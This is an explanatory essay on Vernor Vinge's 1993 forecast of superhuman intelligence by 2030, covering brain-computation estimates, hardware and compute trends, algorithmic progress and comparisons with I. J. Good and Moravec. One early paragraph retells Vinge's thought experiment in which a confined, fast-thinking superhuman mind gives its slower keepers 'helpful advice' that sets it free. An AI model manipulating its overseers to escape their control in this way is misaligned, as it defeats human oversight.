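# Vinge's forecast of superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and how it has fared

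## What did Vinge predict in 1993, and did he stand by it?

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician and science-fiction novelist. In March 1993 he predicted that people would soon create superhuman intelligence, an intellect greater than any human's, and wrote that its arrival before 2005 or after 2030 would surprise him. As of December 2026, four years of that range remain. He called the turning point the Singularity. From then on, he thought, such intellects would drive progress, and human models of the future would stop working. Others had described something similar before him, but Vinge popularised the idea and attached dates to it.

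Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University from 1972 to 2000 and wrote three Hugo-winning novels, according to *The Singularity*, a special report by Zorpette, Horgan and colleagues (2008) in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He made the prediction as an invited speaker at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993. The organisers wanted speculation, and the symposium looked at space exploration over the next thousand years, according to NASA's catalogue entry for *Vision 21* (1993). Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, also spoke there. Vinge's paper, "The Coming Technological Singularity: How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", takes up twelve pages of the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993).

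By 1993 Vinge had been discussing the idea for ten years. In a 2008 interview that Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he recalled using the word "singularity" on a panel at an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon in 1982. He said that Moravec, whom he met there, agreed with everything except the word, because anyone taking part in the change would find it smooth and quite clear. In January 1983 Vinge wrote in the magazine Omni that "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own". The passage, which gives no year, is the earliest citation under *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. Stewart Brand (1999) reported in *The Singularity* that Vinge, in a 1985 afterword to his stories, expected the event within his readers' lifetimes. That is much looser than his 1993 forecast for NASA, since a twenty-year-old reader in 1985 could hope to live past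 2040.

### What would count as the event

Vinge borrowed "singularity" from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which some regularity breaks down or the rules change. Nothing has to become infinite, as he noted in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (September 2005). Decades earlier, the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word for a point at which technological progress gets so fast that human affairs cannot go on as before. Vinge's meaning was narrower. He considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, so very fast progress under human direction would not fulfil his forecast. Without superhuman intellect, he thought, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

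Vinge illustrated the difference with a comparison that the philosopher Max More quotes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. Mark Twain, brought forward to 1997, could be caught up in a day or two, but a goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". In this comparison, humans after the Singularity are in the goldfish's position.

Vinge took the mechanism from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than humans could, that machine could design a still better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Vinge added that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can test them, while humans can simulate outcomes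 in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran those simulations even faster would differ from humans roughly as much as humans differ from other animals, and he saw no reason why each round of improvement should not take less time than the one before.

The "event" that Vinge expected between 2005 and 2030 is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He thought an intelligence explosion would follow, but his dates don't cover it. If someone built a superhuman system in 2029 and no explosion followed, Vinge would have been right about the date but wrong about the consequences.

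He also distinguished two grades of superhuman mind, which affects how hard his forecast is to meet. The distinction arose from an argument about whether people could keep such a mind confined. He asked readers to imagine being shut in their house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times slower. Over some years of their own time, they would surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. At that ratio, a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the masters. Vinge called this kind of mind, human in character but much faster, weakly superhuman, and he guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time (three weeks would be about 57,000 years for the mind itself).

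Vinge argued that strong superhumanity would take more than faster processing. He asked his audience whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach a single human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life. He allowed that the result might be different if the mind were cleverly rewired first. He could not say exactly what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, but he expected such minds to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He thought most speculation about superintelligence concerned the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to what the world would look like after superintelligence arrived.

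Vinge did not say explicitly whether his dates cover weak superhumanity, but he called the fast-thinking mind a form of superintelligence, so on a plain reading it is enough. His later definition was stricter. In notes for a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, and again in 2010, he described creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". A machine that outthinks everyone at mathematics but has no gift for fiction might meet the 1993 definition, but it would not meet the later one. Vinge kept the same years and did not comment on the change in definition.

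### Two deadlines in one essay

In the abstract of the NASA paper, Vinge wrote that people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, and that the human era would end "shortly after". Counted from the symposium, the thirty years ended in March 2023.

This claim is about having the means to create superhuman intelligence, which is hard to check. A civilisation may have everything it needs without having combined it or knowing that it has it. Only building a superhuman intelligence would prove conclusively that the means exist. On any ordinary reading, though, "shortly after" limits the leeway to a few years.

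In the body of the paper he went further, saying he believed that the creation itself "will occur during the next thirty years", or by 2023. He added in a parenthesis that the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years. The deadline "within thirty years" moves forward each time someone repeats it, so a person could announce it in 1963 and again in 1993 without ever being late. Vinge did not want to do the same, so he named years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

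The essay therefore has a soft deadline in the spring of 2023, from its abstract, and a firmer one at the end of 2030, from its range of dates. Critics can already ask whether anyone had the means to create superhuman intelligence by the first deadline, but they have to wait to judge the second. The range is the fairer test, because Vinge offered it as the more exact version of his forecast and kept repeating it. A slightly changed text of the essay, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), has no abstract and mentions the thirty years only alongside the range.

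A passing remark also suggests Vinge's central guess. Near the end of his description of the runaway, he wrote that he would feel more comfortable looking at these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty", which would put them around 2013. The remark is too casual to score as a forecast, but it suggests that he saw 2030 as the late end of the range and would not have been astonished if they had happened much sooner.

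Vinge gave no probability to show what he meant by "surprised", and people can be surprised by things to which they had given one chance in five or one in a hundred. Read literally, his sentence also covers only a Singularity that occurs too early or too late, and leaves out the possibility that it never occurs. That omission matters because Vinge grants in the next part of the essay that it may never happen. He cited Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against machine minds, and the possibility that single neurons compute far more than most people assume, in which case the computers of 1993 fell far short of the brain.

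It helps to separate the two quantities. Let *q* be the chance that superhuman intelligence ever arrives, and *s* the chance that, if it does, it arrives outside the window of 2005 to 2030. Then

P(arrival inside the window) = *q* × (1 − *s*).

Vinge published no such numbers, but suppose for illustration that his surprise meant *s* = 10%. With *q* at 95%, he was giving about 86% to the window. With *q* at 60%, he was giving it 54%, and he could still have written the same sentence in good faith. The tone of the 1993 paper suggests a high *q*. In the abstract he made the forecast with a plain "will" and no "if", and he later called the Singularity's coming an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness and the possibilities of technology. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so anyone who forbids it merely hands it to someone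 else. But even his claim of inevitability was conditional, because he said the Singularity will happen *if* it can.

The early end of Vinge's window has attracted less interest. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005, and it didn't, though this was the easier half of the forecast to get right.

### Four routes to one event

The prediction was never only about AI. Vinge listed four ways in which the event might come about:

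- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- interfaces so intimate that the people using them reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

On the first route, Vinge had little doubt that if people could build human-level AI, they could build a more intelligent machine shortly afterwards. Human-level AI, which many now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches people across the range of intellectual work. In 2008 he joked that computers would be as smart as humans, "but only briefly."

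Vinge grouped the networks and interfaces under the name intelligence amplification, or IA, which meant raising human ability through computers instead of building a separate mind. He thought IA was very likely the easier route. He argued that the hardest development problems are already solved in humans, and that adding to a working mind should be simpler than working out what a mind is and then building one. His example was a person with a PhD and a good workstation, who even in 1993 could "probably max any written intelligence test in existence". He described this as an increase over natural intelligence "in some sense". He plainly did not think the Singularity had already happened, so he did not consider top marks on written tests sufficient for it.

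Having several routes to superhuman intelligence raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each of the four routes independently had a 30% chance of success by 2030, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Vinge reasoned similarly, without the arithmetic. He gave the variety of routes as a reason for confidence in 1993, and in the notes for a July 2010 talk (Vinge, 2010) he called the breadth of projects one of the strongest arguments for the Singularity's likelihood.

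But the four routes are not independent. Vinge wrote in the 1993 paper that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, whose steady improvement was also his main reason for the date. Ten years later he added that the biological route depends on hardware too, indirectly. If hardware had stalled in 2000, all four would have suffered, so having four routes made success not much more likely than having one.

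Another problem with this breadth is that some of the routes are hard to check. Anyone can test a machine by setting it a task, but it is much less obvious how to tell when a network and its users have "woken up", or when a person with a very good interface should "reasonably" count as superhuman. Vinge conceded in his 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum that a pure Internet route would leave the most room to argue about whether the Singularity had happened. The fact that people with phones know a great deal would not be enough to show that the forecast had come true by that route.

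A slow arrival would also be harder to date than a sudden one. Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the whole transition takes perhaps a hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" over years or decades, whose beginning and end people might dispute. Hard takeoffs frightened him. He told Orban that most of his friends thought them terribly unlikely, but he did not rule them out.

### The same years, with more conditions

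In 1997 the artist and futurist Natasha Vita-More asked Vinge whether he had changed his mind about when the Singularity might occur. He had not. According to More, who quotes the interview, he said he would be surprised if it came "before 2004 or after 2030". The 2004 is probably a slip, his own or the transcriber's, because he later gave 2005 again. In notes he added to the essay in 2003, reprinted in *Technological Singularity* (2013), he still called the time range "reasonable". In June 2008 he told readers of IEEE Spectrum that he stood by 2030. Two years later he reported that friends kept asking him whether the Singularity was on schedule, and he said that it was, repeating the 1993 dates.

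Vinge kept the same range for seventeen years, in a field where Platt's complaint about sliding deadlines was fair. The conditions around the dates did change. In the 1997 interview Vinge also said that he did not regard the event as a certainty, calling it "simply one of the more plausible scenarios". This is a modest claim about *q* in the formula above, and he would not have put it that way if he had thought *q* was 95%.

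Much of Vinge's doubt was about software. He had already spoken conditionally to Wired in 1995, saying "If we ever succeed in making machines as smart as humans" (archived by Elon University). Salon (1999) reported that he saw the complexity of software as the main obstacle to intelligent computers, though he did not think it ruled them out. He had just published a novel, *A Deepness in the Sky*, set in a universe where very large software problems have no solution. In the 2003 notes, he criticised his 1993 passage on how the Singularity might fail. He had focused on the raw power of the brain and missed what he now considered the strongest argument against him, that people might build the hardware but be unable to organise the parts into anything superhuman.

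He gave this possibility a half-serious law, as a counterpoint to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The law holds that the best achievable effectiveness of software, *E*, grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, *H*:

*E* = *k* × log *H*.

If *H* doubles every two years, log *H* rises by the same amount every two years, and so does *E*. Exponential progress in chips then produces only linear progress in what computers can do, so there is no runaway.

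By 2005 he was presenting the Singularity as one scenario among several. In his *Talk for USENIX'05* (April 2005), he advised an audience of programmers against accepting any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection. He then described four futures: a common weakness in semiconductors disables computers, progress levels off and programmers live with old code forever, the Singularity happens, or microchips enforce the law everywhere. His advice is hard to reconcile with the 1993 paper, which based its date largely on extrapolating one trend. He still rated the Singularity the most likely future that was not a disaster. In September 2005 he told another audience that it was "not at all a sure thing".

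Vinge gave his fullest account of how the Singularity might fail to happen in a February 2007 talk to the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco. In his scenario, large software projects fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop wanting faster machines that nobody can use properly. Manufacturers slow down, and Moore's Law ends even though no physical barrier prevents further progress. Research that needed the next generation of computers stagnates, and strong AI is never developed. Vinge called this the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured nerds in old-folks' homes in 2040, wondering where the Singularity was.

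He followed this with three longer-range futures for a humanity without superhuman minds. In one, nations return to nuclear confrontation and eventually fight the war. In another, population settles at around three billion and a long good age begins. In the third, which he found most plausible, civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers. He put a note at the top of his slides to make clear that he was not recanting and still regarded the Singularity as "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future". The Long Now Foundation's summary, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), omits "non-catastrophic", which makes his claim stronger than it was.

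From 2005 to 2010, Vinge's standard description of the Singularity was the "most likely non-catastrophic outcome." This is a weaker claim than it sounds, because it can be true even if the Singularity is unlikely. If catastrophe had a 40% chance, the Singularity 25%, and two less dramatic futures 20% and 15%, the Singularity would still be the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. Someone who made only this claim would have little to explain if 2030 passed with no sign of superhuman intelligence.

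In the 2008 article, Vinge restated the 1993 claim in a form that closes the gap in the original. He wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity *had not happened* by 2030, with showstopping catastrophes as the only exception. On this wording, the Singularity never happening would count against him as much as a delay. This is the version to judge him by, because it has a date, he named the exception in advance, and he wrote it after a decade of thinking about software and the other ways he might be wrong. Two months before the article, he had told Orban that progress towards the Singularity had gone along "without too many great surprises".

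In the July 2010 notes, Vinge went back to his earlier, looser wording. He told friends who asked about the schedule that he still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, and on the 1993 timetable. He kept the same dates, but this was a weaker commitment than the one he had made in IEEE Spectrum.

Vinge died in La Jolla, California, on 20 March 2024, at the age of 79. The thirty-year period in his 1993 abstract had ended a year earlier, but his window of 2005 to 2030 still had almost seven years left.

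## Why did he expect it by 2030, and has the hardware argument held up?

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) based his dates "largely" on the steady growth in computer power. He argued that computers would keep getting faster at a regular rate until they reached hardware parity, the point at which a computer performs as many operations per second as a human brain is thought to. Programmers would then need some years to work out the software, with "lots of false starts and experimentation". Once they had built a mind equal to a human's, they could build a better one shortly afterwards.

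Vinge thought it "probably foolish" to expect human-level AI on hardware weaker than a brain. He allowed one exception, a mind that ran slowly on weaker hardware, but called it far-fetched. Because he expected the software to be difficult, he concluded that self-aware machines would come only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. The forecast therefore has to allow time for software after hardware matches the brain, but he never said how much.

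John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, rejected this order of events. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his former student Moravec (2004) recalled McCarthy writing in many essays that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked theory worth "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". If McCarthy was right, nobody could date human-level AI from a hardware curve. The best answer to him came from Moravec (1998), who argued from experience in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI programs had improved as fast as researchers' machines did. A computer running a million instructions per second (1 MIPS) could track a white line, and one running 100 MIPS could follow a road. Programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built detectors at 10 MIPS and learned typefaces from examples above 100 MIPS.

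The last step of Vinge's argument partly follows from the same trend. If someone had a program equal to a human mind and computers doubled in speed every 18 months, the program would run ten times as fast after five years and a million times as fast after thirty. That is enough for weak superhumanity, which means thinking faster than a human, but strong superhumanity would also need better software.

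### How much computing does a brain do?

Moravec supplied the estimate of the brain that Vinge relied on. He started from the retina, because neuroscientists understood it fairly well and because robot-vision programs did a similar job. The human retina has about 100 million neurons and sends its output down an optic nerve of a million fibres. Each fibre reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection. So matching a retina takes

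100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 per second = 1 billion operations per second.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled this up to the whole brain by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion (10¹³) operations per second. About ten years later he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain's 1,500 cubic centimetres are about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 100 trillion (10¹⁴). In the 1970s he had compared the brain's switching operations with those of computer circuits and got about one trillion, so his estimate rose a hundredfold in roughly 25 years.

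Moravec checked his figure for the brain against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about one thirtieth of that figure. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the check adds little support for his figure.

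Other methods give much larger numbers. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom counted signals between neurons. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 connections each, about 100 signals per second along each connection and 5 bits per signal. That gives about 10¹⁷ operations per second, a thousand times Moravec's later figure. Bostrom treated this as an upper bound, since the brain seems to do much of its work redundantly. In a 2020 review for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ would be needed. The range of estimates had not narrowed much after two more decades of neuroscience.

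### How one number moves the date by decades

In August 1992 Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, held a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". According to Vinge, most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Some thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's computing power. A few others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion.

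Each tenfold increase takes about 3.32 doublings. If computers were *n* orders of magnitude short of the brain in 1992, and their speed doubled every *d* years, then

year of parity ≈ 1992 + 3.32 × *n* × *d*.

If hardware power doubles every 18 months, it grows by an order of magnitude about every five years. At that rate, closing a gap of three orders of magnitude takes 15 years and gives parity in 2007. If the gap is ten orders, parity takes 50 years and arrives in 2042, twelve years after Vinge's window closes, without counting any time to develop the software.

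The doubling time also matters. According to Moravec, it was two years for decades after the war, fell to 18 months in the 1980s and seemed to be about 12 months by the late 1990s. The table counts from August 1992 and uses 10 billion operations per second, the round figure in Netlib's *High Performance Computing*, as the speed of that year's fastest computer.

| Gap in 1992 | Implied speed of the brain | Parity if speed doubles every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
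|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 orders | 10¹³ (Moravec, 1988) | 2002 | 2007 | 2012 |
| 4 orders | 10¹⁴ (Moravec, 1998) | 2005 | 2012 | 2019 |
| 7 orders | 10¹⁷ (Bostrom's upper bound) | 2015 | 2027 | 2039 |
| 10 orders | 10²⁰ (the workshop's pessimists) | 2025 | 2042 | 2059 |

If computing power doubles every 18 months, parity falls inside Vinge's window only if the gap was between about 2.5 and 7.7 orders of magnitude. The workshop's range extended higher than that. Vinge knew of the disagreement and sided with the majority, whose estimate of ten to forty years gives a range of 2002 to 2032. He may have based his 2005–2030 window on that similar range, though he did not say so. If he did, he left almost no time for developing the software at the late end of the window.

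### What could have stopped it

In 1993, Vinge described what people would see if his forecast was wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The world would have some very powerful machines but no way to improve them further. Digital signal processing might be superb, but nothing would ever "wake up". He thought people would probably see this as a golden age, although it would also be the end of progress.

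By 2003 software worried him more, and he named his half-serious logarithmic law Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. Under this law, each tenfold increase in speed would bring only as much gain as the one before. Vinge said the trends to watch in the coming years were progress with large software projects and progress in applying biological models to massively parallel systems, in which very many processors work at once. He hoped biology might show people how to "teach" machines, or grow them as an embryo grows, instead of writing out everything they do. In his 2007 talk, he listed several symptoms of failure, one of which was that creating software remained a job for software engineers.

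### What the hardware did

Supercomputers reached Moravec's figures early. The American machine ASCI White had a theoretical peak of 12.3 trillion operations per second, according to TechRepublic's *Supercomputer speed records*, but it managed only 7.2 trillion on Linpack, the standard test. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10 trillion on the test in June 2002, scoring 35.86 trillion, according to TOP500, which ranks supercomputers. BlueGene/L, built by IBM for the US nuclear weapons programme, passed Moravec's higher estimate of 100 trillion in March 2005, the year Vinge's window opened. It scored 135.3 trillion, according to the official announcement, *NNSA/LLNL supercomputer breaks computing record* (2005).

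The fastest machine did about 1 trillion operations per second in 1997 and 33.86 quadrillion in 2013, according to the list in *Fastest supercomputer by year*. The top speed doubled about every 13 months, faster than the 18 months in the worked example. Vinge (2010) was right when he told an AI conference, in *The Technological Singularity*, that computing was still on track with the hardware side of Moravec's picture. The American supercomputer Summit passed Bostrom's 10¹⁷ operations per second in 2018.

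These comparisons are rough, because Linpack counts high-precision arithmetic and Moravec counted simple instructions. Moravec doubted that anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to build one artificial human, and he expected AI research to wait for cheap hardware. Single chips took another decade or so to reach these speeds. Nvidia's P100 graphics processor passed 10 trillion operations per second in 2016, and its V100 passed 100 trillion in 2017, using the low-precision arithmetic that suits AI. In 2024 the company xAI put 100,000 of Nvidia's later H100 chips in one data centre, with a combined theoretical peak in low precision of about 10²⁰ operations per second, the pessimists' figure.

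One hardware curve, processor clock speed, did level off when Vinge had said hardware progress might. For decades, engineers had made processors faster mainly by raising clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion steps per second in late 2004, and Intel dropped its plans for a 4-billion version. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop chips ran at only about 6 billion. The cause was heat, which had little to do with the difficulty of automating design that Vinge had feared. Manufacturers responded by putting more processors on each chip, so total computing power kept growing.

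This change favoured the second trend that Vinge had said to watch. Artificial neural networks, which are loosely modelled on the brain, consist of many simple calculations that parallel chips can do at the same time. Engineers train these networks on examples instead of programming their behaviour, which is close to the "teaching" he had hoped for. This approach led to large language models, the neural networks trained on vast amounts of text that underlie today's leading AI systems. The code that trains one is short compared with large software projects, and most of the model's abilities are stored in numbers it has learned from data. AI developers largely avoided the problem of software complexity, so the first of his two trends was less useful for judging AI's prospects than he expected.

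Training also changed how much hardware is enough, because Moravec's estimate is for running a mind, and teaching one takes far more computing. In 1998 he predicted that large computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would process the training data, and that manufacturers would copy the results into every robot. The leading models of 2026 took up to about 10²⁶ operations to train, and some may have taken more. A brain would need about 32,000 years to do that many at Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 32 years at Bostrom's 10¹⁷, which is roughly the time it takes to raise and educate a scientist. On either figure, the hardware came first, as Vinge had predicted.

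### Hardware or method?

Training computation grew much faster than the trend Vinge relied on. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing used to train language models grew by a factor of about 10 million in a decade. Moore's Law would give a factor of 32 over ten years. The remaining factor of about 300,000 came chiefly from companies buying far more chips, running them for longer and designing them specially for AI. The steady hardware improvement Vinge relied on made this growth affordable, but he could not have predicted the growth from that trend, because most of it depended on how much companies chose to spend.

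Better methods contributed too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how much. They combined 1,324 test results from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks and gave each model a single capability score, *C*. They then related the score to the number of operations used in training, *F*:

*C* = *k* × log *F* + *b*.

Here *k* is the gain from more computation, and *b* rises as methods improve. If *b* stays fixed, capability grows only as the logarithm of computation, which is Murphy's Counterpoint. Their average value for *k* was 0.168, using natural logarithms. OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 1.60 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 2.65. With no change in method, closing that gap would take about 500 times the computation, which would take 18 years if chips doubled in power every two years. OpenAI closed the gap in about two and a half years, with more spending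 and better methods.

Vinge's law seems roughly right for any one method, but it did not hold AI back, because the methods kept changing. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given score fell about sixfold each year. Improved methods alone would have raised the best models' scores by about 0.3 points a year, and the scores actually rose by 0.55. By these estimates, slightly over half of the progress came from better methods and the rest from more computation. The estimates are very uncertain, because the sixfold figure could be anywhere from 1 to 50, depending on which family of models they used to estimate *k*.

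Whether progress looks logarithmic also depends on the unit. Ho and colleagues found that their score tracks the logarithm of a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long they take a person. Together, their two formulas imply that the time horizon grows roughly as *F* to the power 0.62. A tenfold increase in computation therefore adds 0.39 to the score and makes the time horizon about four times as long. Vinge never said how to measure the "effectiveness" of software, so the same evidence could support or contradict his law.

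Other estimates of how much better methods contributed differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper led by Ho, concluded that recent gains had probably come mostly from growth in computation. By contrast, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that the computation needed to match an existing level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. This estimate includes improvements made after initial training, which the 2024 paper left out.

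The most recent evidence comes from Anthropic, a leading AI company. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any later training. Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that Kaplan credited this efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

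Kaplan's data include a clear example of progress from improved methods. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The models therefore improved without better pretraining, but reinforcement learning also uses computation, and the example doesn't show how much extra hardware it required.

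Method and hardware are also hard to separate, because some methods are much better only on large computers. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. On small training runs, the transformer and later refinements together cut the computing needed by a factor of less than ten. At the scale of 2023, they estimated, the change of design alone cut it by a factor of 352. They had to extrapolate, as their own models had at most 29 million adjustable numbers. If they are right, a researcher with the computers of 1993 could have invented the transformer and seen little reason to prefer it. This is a good argument for Vinge's order of events over McCarthy's, because researchers would have needed the hardware even to recognise the better idea.

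### When computers do the research

In 1993 Vinge's test of failure was whether people could automate design work, and his runaway depends on the same thing. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, put this into a toy model. Let *W* be the world's knowledge and *V* the speed of computers, and suppose that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so that *V* = e^*W*. When a fixed number of unaided humans do the research, *W* grows steadily and *V* grows exponentially, as in Moore's Law. When computers do all the research, *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*. Starting from *V* = 1, and choosing units to avoid constants, the solution is

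*V* = 1 / (1 − *t*),

which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. Murphy's Counterpoint changes the result less than one might think. If computers are only as good at research as the logarithm of their speed, *W* grows exponentially and *V* grows faster still, though it never becomes infinite. For the Counterpoint to prevent a runaway altogether, software would have to stay too poor to do research at all.

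That no longer looks likely. Anthropic gave METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the company's research had sped up over the past year and that AI itself accounted for 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the figure. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that the true share is below 50%, because a company with more productive researchers would also give them more computers for their experiments. In the model he used, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, so ten times the labour with the same computers would make progress only about 3.5 times as fast. Moravec's equations leave out this need for experiments.

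Gundlach and colleagues' result also affects the argument for a runaway. If new methods bring gains only on ever larger computers, AIs that do research could not keep improving themselves on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepted the point but judged the effect small, based on a guess about how AI companies measure their progress. He asked the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

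Hardware could still delay superhuman intelligence beyond 2030. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, noted that AI's time horizon and the computing behind it had both grown exponentially since 2019, but that it was uncertain whether computing would keep growing at that rate through 2030. In their model, spending on computing also drives the discovery of better methods, so if that spending slowed, both sources of progress would slow.

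## How does the forecast compare with those of Good, Moravec and Kurzweil?

I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil also predicted when machines would match or surpass people. Vinge quoted Good's account of the intelligence explosion, including the date Good had given for it, and took his view of computer hardware from Moravec. Kurzweil, an American inventor, published his first dates in 1990 and became more famous for them than the other three did for theirs. Because the four men read and borrowed from one another, their rough agreement on the early twenty-first century is weaker evidence than four independent estimates would be.

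### Good: 1978, then 1994

Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that Good first gave a date in a 1959 report. Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. His guess assumed that somebody would build one within the next 100 years, which he thought was "odds on". Good therefore treated whether it would happen and when as separate questions, which Vinge combined in 1993.

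Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good named a single year, 1978. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the cost, engineers could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for slightly more, a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Science would then develop explosively. "For what it is worth", he guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and cost 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million give or take a factor of ten. He based the cost on a count of the neurons in the cortex but gave no argument for the year.

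Good thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but he also described what computers would do if it had one. They would still be "fantastically useful" for finding information. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired next to the work of gifted people. That is a fair description of what language models could do in about 2023.

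Good's most often quoted forecast, from 1965, is that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Like his "odds on" of 1959, this means only that he put the chance above one half. The abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) mentions only "a few decades", but Muehlhauser, citing page 69 of the paper, reports the date as "c. 1994 ± 10". Good had therefore moved his central date by sixteen years between 1962 and 1970.

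Good's last range, 1984 to 2004, ended just before Vinge's began. Vinge knew that Good had expected the machine by the end of the century. When he wrote in 1993 that an arrival before 2005 would surprise him, he in effect rejected Good's date, which was still seven years away.

Good came closer than Vinge or Moravec to describing how companies build today's leading systems. In 1962 he suggested that programming might not be enough, and that people might have to train brain-like networks, with many parts working in parallel, as they train a baby, by demonstration and reinforcement. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

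### Moravec: a date that depends on who pays

Moravec's dates moved further than Good's, and in 2004 Moravec explained why. In 1974 he thought that engineers could match a brain by linking a million of the new single-chip computers. He expected this to take about ten years and a few billion dollars, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. By the end of the decade he saw that no such programme was coming. He then thought that a supercomputer could match a brain in about twenty years if people tried as hard as the weapons laboratories did. By the mid-1980s even an AI supercomputer seemed unlikely, so he began to ask when computers as cheap as a researcher's own would be fast enough.

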